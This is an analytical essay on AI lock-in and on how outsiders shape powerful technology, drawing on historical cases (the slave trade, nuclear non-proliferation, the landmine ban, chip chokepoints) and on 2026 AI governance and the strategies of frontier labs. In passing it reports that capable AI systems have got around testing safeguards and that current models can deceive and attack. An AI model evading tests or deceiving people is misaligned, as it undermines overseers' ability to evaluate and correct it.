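*AGI and Lock-in* considers a feature of the world locked in when an event greatly narrows the range of ways it could turn out in the long run. According to *What is lock-in*, Riedel had earlier defined lock-in more narrowly, as a singleton run by AGI whose values never change. The broader definition doesn't require a single ruler. If every powerful government came to hold similar values and trained its AI systems to keep them, those values could be locked in even while the governments competed.

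Values have often outlasted the people in power. In 1313 the Mongol rulers of China made the writings of Zhu Xi, a scholar from the dynasty they had overthrown, the standard for the civil service examinations. Candidates studied them under three dynasties, until China abolished the examinations in 1905. A group can also stay in power while its values change. The Chinese Communist Party, which has ruled since 1949, abolished most private business in the 1950s but admitted business owners as members in the early 2000s.

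For someone who leads in AI, the two kinds of lock-in carry different risks. If he secures only his own position, he can still correct a mistake in his aims, but he may also abandon them or come to care only about staying in power. Handing power to an AI with fixed values avoids this danger but leaves him unable to correct anything afterwards.

MacAskill suggests that the American founders may turn out to have locked in some of their values. If the United States gets superintelligence first and builds liberal ideas into the institutions that follow, the Constitution, written in 1787, could influence the world for an extremely long time. But the Constitution also protected slavery, and Americans removed that protection only in 1865, after a civil war. An AI that enforced the original text exactly, with no way to amend it, would have preserved the protection of slavery along with the liberal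 ideas.

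## How people without the technology have changed outcomes

Until someone achieves lock-in, the owners of the best technology have to live with people who can argue with them, vote against them, refuse to supply them or offer them a deal. These people have four main routes to influence:

| Route | What it requires | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading the owners | Access to them, and owners free to act on what they hear | Rivals overtake any owner who agrees |
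| Changing law and norms | A government or public able to punish violations | The owner is out of reach, or thinks its survival is at stake |
| Withholding something they need | Control of an input with no quick substitute | The owner finds a substitute, or someone stronger controls the supplier |
| Bargaining | Something to offer, and a way to enforce the deal | The owner gets its side first and then stops delivering |

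In practice people combine them. British campaigners against slavery first persuaded voters, then used those votes to bargain with politicians, who changed the law.

### Ending the Atlantic slave trade

Around 1800 Britain had the world's strongest navy and a large stake in slavery. British ships carried 52% of the enslaved people taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar. Yet Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to free the slaves in Britain's West Indian colonies. The navy spent decades trying to stop other countries' slave ships.

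In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), the political scientists Kaufmann and Pape call Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They estimate that Britain lost about 5,000 lives, mostly to disease, and an average of 1.78% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867.

Most of the 1.78% is business that Britain gave up. Patrols, diplomacy and courts cost only 0.05% of national income, compensation to slave owners 0.09% and lost customs revenue 0.08%. These add up to 0.22%, about the share that rich countries gave in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996. The estimate for the rest, such as lost exports and higher sugar prices, depends on guesses about how British trade would have grown with slavery. (The separate items add up to 1.95%, but the total seems to leave out lost exports to West Africa,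 perhaps to avoid counting them twice.) Britain clearly gave up a great deal, though, as its share of world sugar production had fallen to 15% by 1850.

Moral disapproval alone didn't bring about abolition. Most Britons thought slavery was wrong by the mid-eighteenth century, but hardly anyone campaigned against it before the 1780s. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, a historian discusses people who were horrified to learn about the slave trade and then did nothing.

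The people who acted were mostly Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists. Kaufmann and Pape argue that they were at least as worried about England as about Africa. The law kept Dissenters out of the universities and many public offices. They saw the slave owners, the aristocracy and the official Church as parts of one corrupt system, and they feared that God would punish the whole country for it. Higher sugar prices mattered much less to them than that.

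In the 1790s, British campaigners against the slave trade could rely on only about thirty members of the House of Commons. But they collected 390,000 signatures on petitions in 1791–92, and by 1807 Britain's aristocratic rulers wanted to look responsive to the public. Banning the slave trade threatened those rulers less than giving more people the vote. Kaufmann and Pape call this a "saintly logroll". In an ordinary logroll, two groups vote for each other's favourite laws. Campaigners who agree only on one moral cause have no other votes to trade, so the politicians who help them gain little except respectability.

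After electoral reform in 1832, the Dissenters made up about 21% of voters, which gave them bargaining power. Between 1835 and 1857, the two main parties finished 4 to 16 percentage points apart in national elections. If one party led by 54% to 46%, the other would have moved ahead if one Dissenter in five had switched to it. In 1841 a government proposed to tax foreign sugar, much of it grown by slaves, no more heavily than British sugar, and the government fell after 33 of its own members abandoned it.

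Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes research by Gwee and Tan on parliamentary votes on whether to end the naval patrols. They found that members voted to keep the patrols mainly because they opposed the slave trade on principle. Gwee and Tan therefore give conviction a larger role than Kaufmann and Pape do, though voters with strong convictions tend to elect members who share them.

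Enslaved people changed the outcome too. In Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, they rose up in 1791 and won independence from France by 1804. A revolt in Jamaica in 1831 failed, but the planters' brutal response helped turn British opinion against slavery.

The British campaign against the slave trade counts against the strongest version of the claim, because people who owned no ships or plantations made those who did give up a very profitable trade. But they did it by winning over Britain, which had the strongest navy. Denmark banned its slave trade before Britain did, but this had little effect on the total number of slaves transported because Denmark carried few and couldn't stop other countries.

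Even Britain did little to end the slave trade by setting an example. Slave traders switched to the flags of countries whose ships Britain had no right to search, and slave ships still carried about 525,000 people a decade across the Atlantic from 1811 to 1850. Britain negotiated search treaties with one country after another, which *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) describes as one of the first international treaty regimes. Ending the trade to Brazil took force. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships. Brazil then enforced its own ban, and arrivals fell from about 54,000 in 1849 to about 3,000 in 1851. Britain could not force the United States to accept searches. It claimed a right to check ships flying the American flag in 1841 but backed down, and the Americans agreed to searches only in 1862, during their civil war.

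Campaigners got Britain to use its navy for abolition, and the navy determined how far abolition could spread. Abolition could also justify conquest. Britain bombarded Lagos in 1851, partly to stop its slave trade, and annexed it ten years later. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* concludes from Britain's campaign against the slave trade that liberals should use force sparingly.

The campaign also worked best from inside the country. Kaufmann and Pape found that foreign campaigners had almost no influence in Britain after the 1780s. British pressure on France hurt French abolitionists, because their opponents could accuse them of helping a rival. If AI is similar, American voters have far more influence over American AI companies than foreign campaigners do.

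### Ireland and the spread of nuclear weapons

In 1958 Ireland had fewer than three million people, no nuclear weapons and no military alliance. Its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, proposed at the United Nations that countries agree to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. American diplomats opposed the idea at first, according to the National Security Archive's *How Ireland helped avoid nuclear war*. The United States was arranging to share nuclear weapons with its NATO allies, and a ban might have interfered with that. But the American ambassador to the UN, Henry Cabot Lodge, admitted that the idea had "great appeal" and would be hard to oppose in public, as O'Driscoll (2025) recounts in *‘A real bell ringer in international politics’*.

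The Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor* credits the persistence of Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, for the resolutions against the spread of nuclear weapons that the General Assembly adopted in 1959, 1960 and 1961. Ronan (1961), an Irish diplomat, reported home on the last of these in *Irish Resolution on Preventing the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. The Irish draft asked the nuclear powers to agree not to give the weapons to anyone else, and asked other countries not to make or accept them. The Irish worded it to avoid the question of sharing weapons within an alliance, so both blocs could vote for it, and it passed unanimously.

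The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. In recognition of Ireland's role, Aiken was the first to sign it, according to the Department of Foreign Affairs' *Disarmament and Non-Proliferation*. The terms suited the nuclear powers well:

| | What they gave up | What they gained |
|---|---|---|
| The five recognised nuclear powers | The right to pass their weapons on to others | They kept their weapons and faced fewer new rivals |
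| Everyone else | The right to make or acquire nuclear weapons | Help with civil nuclear power, neighbours under the same rule, and a promise of talks on disarmament |

The Soviet Union especially wanted to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons, and the United States worried about small wars turning nuclear. They might well have agreed on something similar without Ireland, but each would have distrusted a draft from the other. Agreement would probably have taken longer, and every new nuclear power in the meantime would have made it harder.

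President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. There are now nine. The Irish Times' *Nuclear threat is more real than at any time* (2025) lists India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea besides the original five. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason there aren't more, because the United States also protected many countries that could have built a bomb and pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop trying.

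The countries without nuclear weapons got less than they hoped for from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, so in 1995 they could have refused to renew it until the nuclear powers took firm steps to disarm. They extended it indefinitely instead, in return for further promises, including a ban on all nuclear tests. Negotiators finished the test ban treaty a year later, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999.

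Countries that want a similar treaty on AI face the same risk. The United States and China might willingly agree to keep dangerous AI away from everyone else, which could reduce the danger but also make their own lead more secure.

### Banning landmines without the largest armies

Aiken needed the nuclear powers to agree, but the campaign against antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them, went ahead without the largest military powers. Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. In 1996, talks in which any country could block agreement produced only weak limits, so Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing countries to return to Ottawa the next year to sign a complete ban. The United States wanted an exception for Korea and left the negotiations when the others refused. In December 1997, 122 countries signed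 the Mine Ban Treaty. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have not joined.

Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines. Over fifty countries used to make antipersonnel mines, but only about a dozen still make them or reserve the right to. Recorded deaths and injuries from mines and other explosives left behind by wars fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to under 3,500 in 2013. The true fall was probably larger, since early records missed many victims. New wars, including those in Syria, Ukraine and Myanmar, later pushed the number back up to about 6,300 in 2024.

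The treaty banning antipersonnel mines may have influenced some countries that never joined, including the United States. In the three decades after the Gulf War of 1991, the United States is known to have used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. But mines also slow a fast-moving army, so American generals had other reasons to avoid them.

The mine ban failed where members felt most threatened. Russia laid mines across large parts of Ukraine after its full-scale invasion in 2022. In 2025 five members that border Russia gave the required six months' notice, and Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left that December, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Ukraine couldn't legally leave during a war, so it said it was suspending its obligations, which the treaty doesn't allow either.

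About 160 countries remain in the mine ban treaty, but most have no powerful enemy next door. The withdrawals fit Dafoe's argument about military competition quite well, since a dangerous neighbour had never accepted the norm and the five countries gave it up for that reason, though they had supported it. Mines were also an easy weapon to ban, because they are cheap, old and of limited use to rich armies. Governments that expect AI to decide future wars will be much harder to persuade.

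### ASML and the power to withhold

A chokepoint is a stage of production where everyone depends on one supplier or very few. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on chips. The factories in Taiwan that make Nvidia's best AI chips need these machines, which cost around $200 million or more each. A competitor would also need to replace ASML's specialised suppliers, such as the German company Zeiss, which makes the machines' mirrors.

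In principle, the Netherlands could use ASML to slow down every leading AI company. So far it has mainly used this power against China, under American pressure. In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell one of these machines to China's largest chipmaker. American officials objected, and when the licence ran out in 2019 the government didn't renew it. After the United States tightened its own controls in 2022, the Dutch also began restricting exports of some less advanced machines in September 2023.

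The Dutch had security concerns of their own, but refusing would have been hard. ASML makes its light sources in San Diego, and the United States claims legal control over many foreign products that depend on American technology. The Netherlands also relies on the United States for its defence. If a Dutch government tried to withhold ASML's machines until American AI companies accepted stricter safety rules, the United States could cut off ASML's American parts, and ASML would lose its biggest customers. The United States can therefore make more use of this Dutch chokepoint than the Netherlands can.

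China, which does not depend on another country for protection, won a concession from the United States in 2025 despite being behind it in AI. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for motors, missiles and many other products. In October 2025 it announced much tighter controls on exporting them. Within weeks the two governments reached a truce. China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to thousands of subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

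Withholding chipmaking machines from China, like withholding chips, gives it a reason to make its own. By late 2025, engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype that could produce extreme ultraviolet light but hadn't yet made a working chip. ASML still made about 36% of its 2024 sales in China, mostly of older machines.

### Middle powers and AI in 2026

Middle powers are countries such as Canada, France and Norway, which have money and influence but don't lead in AI. In September 2026 several of their leaders began to organise. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, Wall Street Journal, 2026) describes how it started. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted Canada's Mark Carney about a plan to regulate AI and within ten minutes got the reply "Of course. We're in." Carney has also proposed a "technology stability" body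 to help set norms and limits.

On 21 September Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, published a two-page appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which warns that capable AI systems have recently got around testing safeguards. The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed its call for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States did not join. *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (Hallas, 2026) notes that the plan resembles one from Anthropic, so at least one leading developer may welcome it.

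Middle powers can bargain with access to their markets. Suppose that 20 countries each provide 1.5% of an AI company's revenue, and that obeying a safety rule would cost the company 5% of its revenue. If only one country imposed the rule, the company would rather leave that country than obey. But leaving all 20 would cost it 30%, so it would rather obey if they imposed the rule together. Keeping the countries united is difficult because any one of them could get the newest models before its neighbours by quietly exempting the company.

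On 9 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The list of signatories has kept changing. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine countries and nine companies, with Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone among the countries. Two weeks later Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign on the day, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

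Developers who signed promised to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training. They also promised to support independent testing, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets outsiders test its models on its own terms could make the testing promise without changing anything.

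The French safety group CeSIA says the declaration lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc points out that it sets no shared limits on risk. This criticism seems right about the current text. But the signatories also promised to follow safety standards set or recognised by national authorities, so a government that wrote strict standards could hold them to that promise. Macron wants to go further and let companies sell in a market only if they agree to the principles.

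Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the 2026 UN General Assembly, up from three in 2017. On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (the deadline is from Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*). He called AI "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind" and said power was moving from governments to a few companies and people.

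The next day Guterres told the Security Council that AI companies should be as accountable as those in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to see the proposal through. The General Assembly can't force a country to join a treaty, and the United States and China can each veto a binding resolution in the Security Council.

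The prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, wants countries that buy access to an AI model to have a "kill switch" to cut it off in an emergency. In allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), she says this "has to be a condition of the sale". Such a switch would let Barbados stop its own ministries and banks from using a faulty model, but it wouldn't stop an AI agent running in another country from attacking those banks. Barbados also has fewer than 300,000 people, so an AI company could easily refuse to sell on those terms unless larger countries insisted on them too.

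The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the September calls for pacing and coordination but said the situation needed practical solutions (Aguirre, in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). Aiken's first proposal was also only words, and the treaty took ten years. There may not be that much time to reach an agreement on AI.

### Laws and rulings that changed what developers did

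Binding law has changed what AI companies do, though so far mostly on privacy and copyright. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks, then added age checks and a form Europeans could use to keep their data out of training. In 2024 the Irish regulator took the social network X to court, and X agreed not to train its Grok model on posts it had collected from Europeans over about three months.

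In June 2025 an American judge ruled that Anthropic could legally train its models on books it had bought, but could not keep a library of pirated ones. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files. It still raised $13 billion from investors in the month it settled, and it went on developing new models.

| | Status | Effect on developers |
|---|---|---|
| Italian privacy order, 2023 | Binding | OpenAI added age checks and a way to opt out |
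| Irish court case, 2024 | Binding | X stopped using some data |
| American copyright case, 2025 | Binding settlement | Anthropic paid $1.5 billion and gave up pirated books |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Declaration | None required |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Declaration | Promises on shutdown, disclosure and testing |
| UN framework, November 2026 | Proposal | None required |

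None of the three binding cases affected how fast a company develops more capable AI or who controls it. A California law that took effect in January 2026 comes closer, because it makes large developers publish plans for preventing catastrophes and report serious safety incidents. The leading companies had mostly published such plans already, so the immediate change was small. But a company that breaks its own plan can now face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, whereas before it could drop the plan whenever it liked. (American courts are still hearing the cases about Anthropic's contract terms and OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face.)

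A company can also respond to a law by withholding its products. In 2024 Meta kept its new image-and-text models out of the European Union, blaming unpredictable regulation. The EU is a large market, but a company can do without it for a while. California has more power over OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta because their headquarters and thousands of their staff are there.

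## Whether people with good aims should build the technology themselves

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had founders who thought advanced AI could be extremely dangerous. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, said in 2011 that AI was the risk this century that worried him most. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people almost certainly couldn't stop the development of AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. They and several others announced OpenAI that December. In 2021 Dario Amodei and a group of colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic.

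### The argument for joining

OpenAI's founders set it up as a non-profit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its 2018 charter says OpenAI has to be at the cutting edge to influence how AGI affects society, because campaigning for safety and good policy would not be enough.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) adds that safety researchers who refuse to work with the best models might study the wrong problems. Some dangers may appear only in models close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. If future models are very dangerous, someone also has to produce convincing evidence of the danger, which probably means having such a model to study.

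In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. He wants a "race to the top", in which a careful company succeeds commercially and its rivals copy its precautions.

The argument that careful people should build AI themselves has three premises: AI would arrive about as fast without them, their lead would change what other companies do, and their aims would survive competition and the need for capital.

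A little arithmetic shows how these fit together. Let $r$ be the chance of disaster if an existing company builds the first extremely powerful AI, and $c$ the lower chance if the careful newcomer does. Let $q$ be the newcomer's chance of getting there first, and $a$ the amount by which its arrival raises everyone's risk. Joining makes the world safer if

$$a < q(r - c)$$

Suppose $r$ is 20%, $c$ is 10% and the newcomer has a one-in-four chance of being first. Its carefulness then lowers the overall risk by 2.5 percentage points. If its arrival also makes everyone hurry, and that adds 3 points, the world would have been safer without it. If rivals instead copy its precautions, and both their risk and the newcomer's fall by 3 points, the overall risk falls by 5.5 points. So a newcomer's effect on other companies can easily matter more than how careful it is.

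### Whether AI would have come as fast anyway

Dafoe gives a reason to think that AI was coming whatever any one group did. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he points out that the main ideas behind neural networks became useful only once computing was cheap enough. After that, any PhD student could experiment with them, so somebody would probably have made the same breakthroughs before long.

But safety-minded people did a lot to make AI arrive sooner. By Anthropic's own account, several of its future founders worked out in 2019 how reliably AI improves with more computing power and data, and the same team led the training of GPT-3, one of the first modern language models. People worried about AGI also developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. This method made chatbots safer and made them much better products. Dafoe guesses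 that without them the market might have produced it about two years later. If he is right, safety researchers may have brought the commercial boom forward by up to two years.

Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and held it back from release, using it for safety research instead. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic began to offer Claude the next year. Anthropic's restraint had delayed the AI boom by a few months at most. Google had also built a capable chatbot by then and kept it from the public, so the boom might have started much later if OpenAI had held back too.

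The premise that others will build the technology anyway is more plausible for each company separately than for all of them together. Each founder could say, probably correctly, that the others would carry on without them. But OpenAI was founded partly in response to Google, and Anthropic in response to OpenAI, so the careful people created some of the competition that they later gave as a reason to join.

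The argument about authoritarian governments has a related weakness. Chinese developers learn from American models, including Claude, so a company that builds more capable models to stay ahead of China also gives Chinese companies better models to copy.

### Whether rivals copy a careful leader

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes one way that good practice spreads. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the effects are usually good, but warns that applicants may praise a practice mainly to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of what attracts good staff.

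The best evidence that AI companies copy each other's safety practices is the response to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and that some companies also copied its filters for stopping models from helping people make biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union then began to require policies of this general kind.

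Anthropic probably deserves part of the credit, but outsiders deserve some too. The evaluators now called METR had helped develop the idea, and the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit that November.

Something similar happened with outside evaluators in 2026. In September Amodei promised to give an outside team the kind of access that employees have, much as some bank regulators work inside the banks they supervise. METR began this work at Anthropic in the autumn, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. But the White House accord had recommended similar steps between Amodei's promise and OpenAI's announcement, so OpenAI had at least two reasons to act.

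On 30 November Anthropic said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others. Later the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports. Publishing an essay is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying training for six weeks, so the essay is weak evidence that OpenAI will follow.

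Amodei also announced that after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it to help develop better ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that he recommends 60 to 90 days for the industry. If a company finished a new leading model every 90 days, a 14-day wait would keep the newest one out of this research for about 16% of the time. With a 90-day wait, researchers would always be working with the previous model. The gap suggests that Anthropic thinks it can't wait as long alone as it could if the whole industry did, although Amodei says it may lengthen its wait.

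Amodei accepts that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and that a company can also pull others upward from second place, though less strongly. Mowshowitz objects that if Anthropic could set a good example from second place, it could get much of the benefit without pushing everyone towards superintelligence. Nobody has measured how much influence a company would lose by dropping to second. It might keep a good deal, since OpenAI had the best-known models in 2023 and still adopted a scaling policy like Anthropic's.

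### How OpenAI's structure changed

OpenAI soon needed more computing power than donations could pay for. In 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money but limited the first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in. Anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to become a more ordinary company that the non-profit would no longer control. It said it needed far more capital than it had expected, and that investors providing that much wanted conventional shares.

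Former employees and others objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware had the power to intervene. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the part of the plan that would have ended the non-profit's control. That October it became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the board. The restructuring removed the limit on investors' returns.

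OpenAI's founders wanted to avoid financial pressure, but the company now has shareholders who expect a return on an enormous investment. OpenAI can argue that its non-profit still has the final say and is now among the richest charities in the world. Its charter also commits it to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to help that project instead. In late 2026 OpenAI was competing with Anthropic as hard as ever. OpenAI judges whether a rival is close enough and careful enough, so the clause may never apply.

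### How Anthropic revised its promises

Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable because it did not want to speed up progress. An EA Forum critique, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, argues that Anthropic's leaders had given early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. In 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it described as advancing the frontier, and by November 2026 it had the top-ranked model. The critique relies partly on private impressions, which are hard to check, but Anthropic's position has clearly changed.

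According to PC Gamer, the original version of Anthropic's scaling policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the new version also turned some planned safeguards, such as a high standard of protection against theft, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular reports on the risks from its models, along with a list of safety goals that it would publicly grade itself on but did not promise to meet.

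Anthropic gave several reasons. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but the results were often ambiguous, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had moved slowly. Some of the safeguards it had planned for later models also looked impossible for one company to put in place alone, since protecting a model from the most capable foreign spies would probably require government help. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of regulation.

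Anthropic had always said it might revise the policy, but many readers took the pause as a firm promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders think the company broke its word, and that some no longer trust any AI company's safety commitments.

Later versions made smaller changes. In April, version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. Version 3.2 gave more power over outside reviews to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It keeps a separate section of recommendations for the industry and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

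Anthropic removed its promise to pause before the promise had forced it to stop anything. Nine months later, it voluntarily delayed training, which is evidence that its leaders still care about safety. But Anthropic was in first place and could take precautions that would have left a company in third place too far behind. A delay while Anthropic was behind would be stronger evidence.

A newer test is whether investors will accept caution, because Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. The shares rose about 7% on the morning Amodei announced the delay, but this is weak evidence that investors will accept caution, since rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the same weekend.

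### The case for staying out

More than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. One speaker, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic over safety. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company.

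Critics disagree about what is wrong with the argument for joining. Some think nobody can yet make superintelligence safe, however careful they are. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take this view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and want an international ban. If they are right, $r$ and $c$ in the formula above are nearly equal, so a careful newcomer gains almost nothing by being first and does harm if it speeds up development at all.

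Anthropic has described a pessimistic scenario in which AI safety is essentially unsolvable. In that case, its job would be to collect the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that the world could prevent the development of dangerous AI. It also said people should act as if this scenario might be true until they have good evidence against it. The critics complain, in part, that a company competing for first place isn't acting that way.

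Others doubt the company's incentives more than its technical chances. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, objected that the 2023 statement never discussed what founders, funders and employees stood to gain by going faster, or why other companies would pay attention to Anthropic's safety research. Amodei now answers the second objection with his "race to the top" argument. He answers the first by saying that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that it sometimes makes substantial sacrifices of this kind, but finds other decisions deeply disappointing.

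Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself and notes that Amodei proposed slowing the race while his company was winning it. A slowdown that kept companies in their current order would benefit the leader. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI had made a similar point in June, saying that no single company should decide the pace of AI.

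Amodei doesn't really disagree. That month he asked for binding rules that could block or reverse the release of an unsafe model, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). But a company that helps write the law can also weaken it. Mowshowitz judged that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so many state laws. In November Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

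Anthropic's main reply to those who want it to stop is that others would continue. In June it argued that a pause by one company would mostly change who leads (Quartz, 2026), and that a real slowdown needs several leading developers in different countries to stop and check on each other. Amodei still calls a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

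He has changed his mind about slowing down. He argues that extra time would have been of little use in 2023, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can deceive and attack, so he thinks researchers could learn a great deal from them in an extra year or two.

This answer weakens the older argument that safety researchers must build frontier models. If today's models are so informative, outside researchers can learn a lot from them too. Anyone can download models that are only months behind the best, and a few evaluators now work inside the leading companies. Outsiders still can't decide how a company trains its next model, which is probably the best remaining research argument for building frontier models.

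### Founding, joining, advising or opposing

Dafoe faced this choice while he was running the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group he had founded, and informally advising Legg and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. He joined DeepMind in 2021 because he thought he would understand its decisions better from the inside and could reach more of the people making them.

His reason is a little surprising, because he is known for arguing that competition forces people's choices. He thinks a few people matter a great deal at turning points, so it helps to advise them and to strengthen leaders who are careful, competent and wise. He considers Hassabis and Legg examples, though they were his bosses. The two ideas are compatible if competition ensures that someone will build AGI but leaves its builders some freedom over how. The research group also did well after he left, so he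 gave up less by leaving than a founder might fear.

| | What it can change | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Founding a company | What rivals copy, and perhaps who leads | Adding a competitor, and depending on investors |
| Joining one | Particular decisions, and how much work goes into safety | Making the company faster, with little say over how it uses the work |
| Advising or evaluating | What leaders and the public know | Leaders may ignore the advice or withdraw access |
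| Opposing from outside | Laws, and what the public will accept | Slowing only the companies that respond to pressure |

Employees have the most influence when many act together and the company can't easily replace them. Employees at all the leading American companies signed the July petition on pacing AI. Axios reported that one signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared a coming explosion in AI's abilities to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said companies had to coordinate to slow down.

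A single person or team has much less power. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on the control of superintelligence. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024, saying the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike joined Anthropic. Leaving let him take his skills to a company he trusted more, but it didn't make OpenAI keep its promise.

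Outsiders have changed some decisions that insiders couldn't. The attorneys general kept OpenAI's non-profit in control when management had planned otherwise. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Anthropic announced its waiting period the same month, although Amodei had been worrying about the problem since at least September.

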